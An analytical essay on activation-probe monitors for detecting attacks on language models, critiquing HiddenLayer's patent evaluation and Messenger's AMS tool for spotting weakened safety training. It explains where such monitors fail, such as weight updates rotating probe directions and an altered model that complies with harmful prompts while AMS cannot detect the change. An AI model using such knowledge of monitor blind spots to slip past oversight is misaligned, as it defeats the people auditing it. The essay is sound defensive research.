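The claims in HiddenLayer's patent, *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis* (US 12549598), cover multimodal prompts, but the only experiment it reports used typed prompts. One arrangement it describes converts all input to text before the language model receives it.

The classifiers' average accuracy was 99.93%, but they could have achieved this by recognizing whether a prompt came from HackAPrompt, the contest that supplied the attacks, or from Open-Orca, the source of the benign prompts. Accuracy was also almost identical at every layer, as would be expected if superficial differences in wording were enough to tell the prompts apart, though this doesn't prove that they were.

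As a check, the inventors assigned the labels at random and trained again, and accuracy was no higher than 51%. This rules out some mistakes, such as an evaluation that would give a high score whatever the labels were, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut.

Suppose there are 100 contest entries labelled "attack" and 100 Open-Orca prompts labelled "benign". A classifier that recognizes only the source gets all 200 right. After the labels are shuffled, about half the prompts from each source have each label, so its accuracy falls to about 50%. A classifier that had learned to recognize attacks would also fall to about 50%, because shuffling breaks the link between attacks and their labels too. The check therefore can't show which of the two the classifier learned.

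A better check would swap the sources of the harmless prompts and the attacks. The inventors could have tested the trained classifiers on harmless prompts written by contest entrants, and on attacks hidden among ordinary Open-Orca tasks. If the classifiers had learned to recognize a prompt's source instead of an attack, they would have flagged the harmless prompts and missed the attacks. Testing the patent's multimodal claims this way would require both harmless examples and attacks from every source of photographs and recordings.

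### When the model's weights change

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of a model. Suppose violations differ from permitted requests by 4 units, entirely along the direction the probe measures. If an update rotates this difference by 60° without changing its length, the probe measures a difference of only 2 units, and the old threshold may miss most violations. Replacing an image encoder or adapter could have a similar effect for photographs, even if the language model's weights stayed the same.

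Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, provides evidence that changes in weights can move such directions. He built a tool, AMS, to find out whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. It runs 16 pairs of harmful and benign typed prompts through the model for each of three safety concepts, and finds the direction between the two averages. It then computes

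$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\sigma},$$

where the two means are average positions along that direction and $\sigma$ measures the spread within the groups. With means of 6 and 1 and a spread of 1, the separation is 5. AMS passes a model above 3.5 and reports a serious problem below 2. If a trusted copy of the model is available, AMS also checks whether the direction has rotated.

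Messenger tested 14 text models, including some that others had altered to stop them refusing. On harmful content, the two models without safety training had separations below 1, so the difference a probe would look for had largely disappeared. An altered version of Llama-3.1-8B had a separation of 3.3, down from 5.7. At one layer, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the original, so a probe using the original direction at that layer would detect about 30% of the remaining separation.

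In an altered version of Gemma-2-9B, the direction rotated but the separation barely changed, from 4.7 to 4.5. The model complied with 100% of harmful test prompts, up from 5%. Messenger says comparing the model with a trusted copy detects this change. But the average cosine similarity was about 0.84, and the separation at the selected layer differed by about 15%. Both are within his limits for passing, 0.8 and 20%, so the claim seems to depend on checking other layers, where the similarity fell as low as 0.70.

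Another model kept both the separation and the direction, yet complied with 97% of the harmful prompts. AMS couldn't detect that change at any layer Messenger tried. An operator's probe for harmful requests might still work on such a model, since the model still represents them differently from benign ones, but the probe's score would no longer indicate whether the model would refuse.

Messenger estimated how well AMS would do on a new model by setting the thresholds using 13 models and classifying the remaining one, repeating this for each model. AMS classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%. Two of the errors are debatable. For example, AMS judged Mistral-7B-Instruct to have a serious problem. This counted as an error because the model was marketed as safety-trained, but it complied with 95% of the harmful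 prompts. The individual measurements are also uncertain, since 26 of the 42 confidence intervals included the passing threshold.

This evidence concerns text models, and mostly deliberate attempts to weaken them, so it doesn't show that a routine update would break a probe. Even so, a sensible precaution is for the operator to keep a fixed set of labelled requests, including some that combine images, audio and text, and run it after every change to the model, the encoders or the adapters. Saving the new activations and retraining the probe takes far less work than collecting the examples did.

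Determined adversaries can evade activation monitors, so an operator should have other safeguards as well.

### Who can read the activations

Most of these methods require access to the model's internals. A company that uses a hosted model through an API normally receives only the answer and perhaps some word probabilities, so it can't add a probe, steer the model or run AMS. An outside auditor often lacks this access too and may have to judge a monitoring system from the provider's own figures.

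One way around this is to monitor a different model. *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis* claims the use of a proxy, which can be a quantized copy that stores its numbers less precisely and needs less computing power. Such a copy may be close enough to the original. When Messenger reduced Llama-3.1-8B from 16 bits per number to 4, the separation for each safety concept changed by at most 4.4%. But only someone with the original weights can make such a copy, so an outsider would have to use an unrelated surrogate, as in the whitening tests.

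The provider could instead run a probe on the auditor's behalf and return only the scores. This would keep the weights private and take little compute, since AMS runs in 10 to 40 seconds on one GPU. The auditor could choose the test requests and keep their labels secret, which would make it harder for the provider to tune the detector to the test. The auditor would still have to trust that the scores came from the model that customers use, with the same encoders and the same version of the weights.
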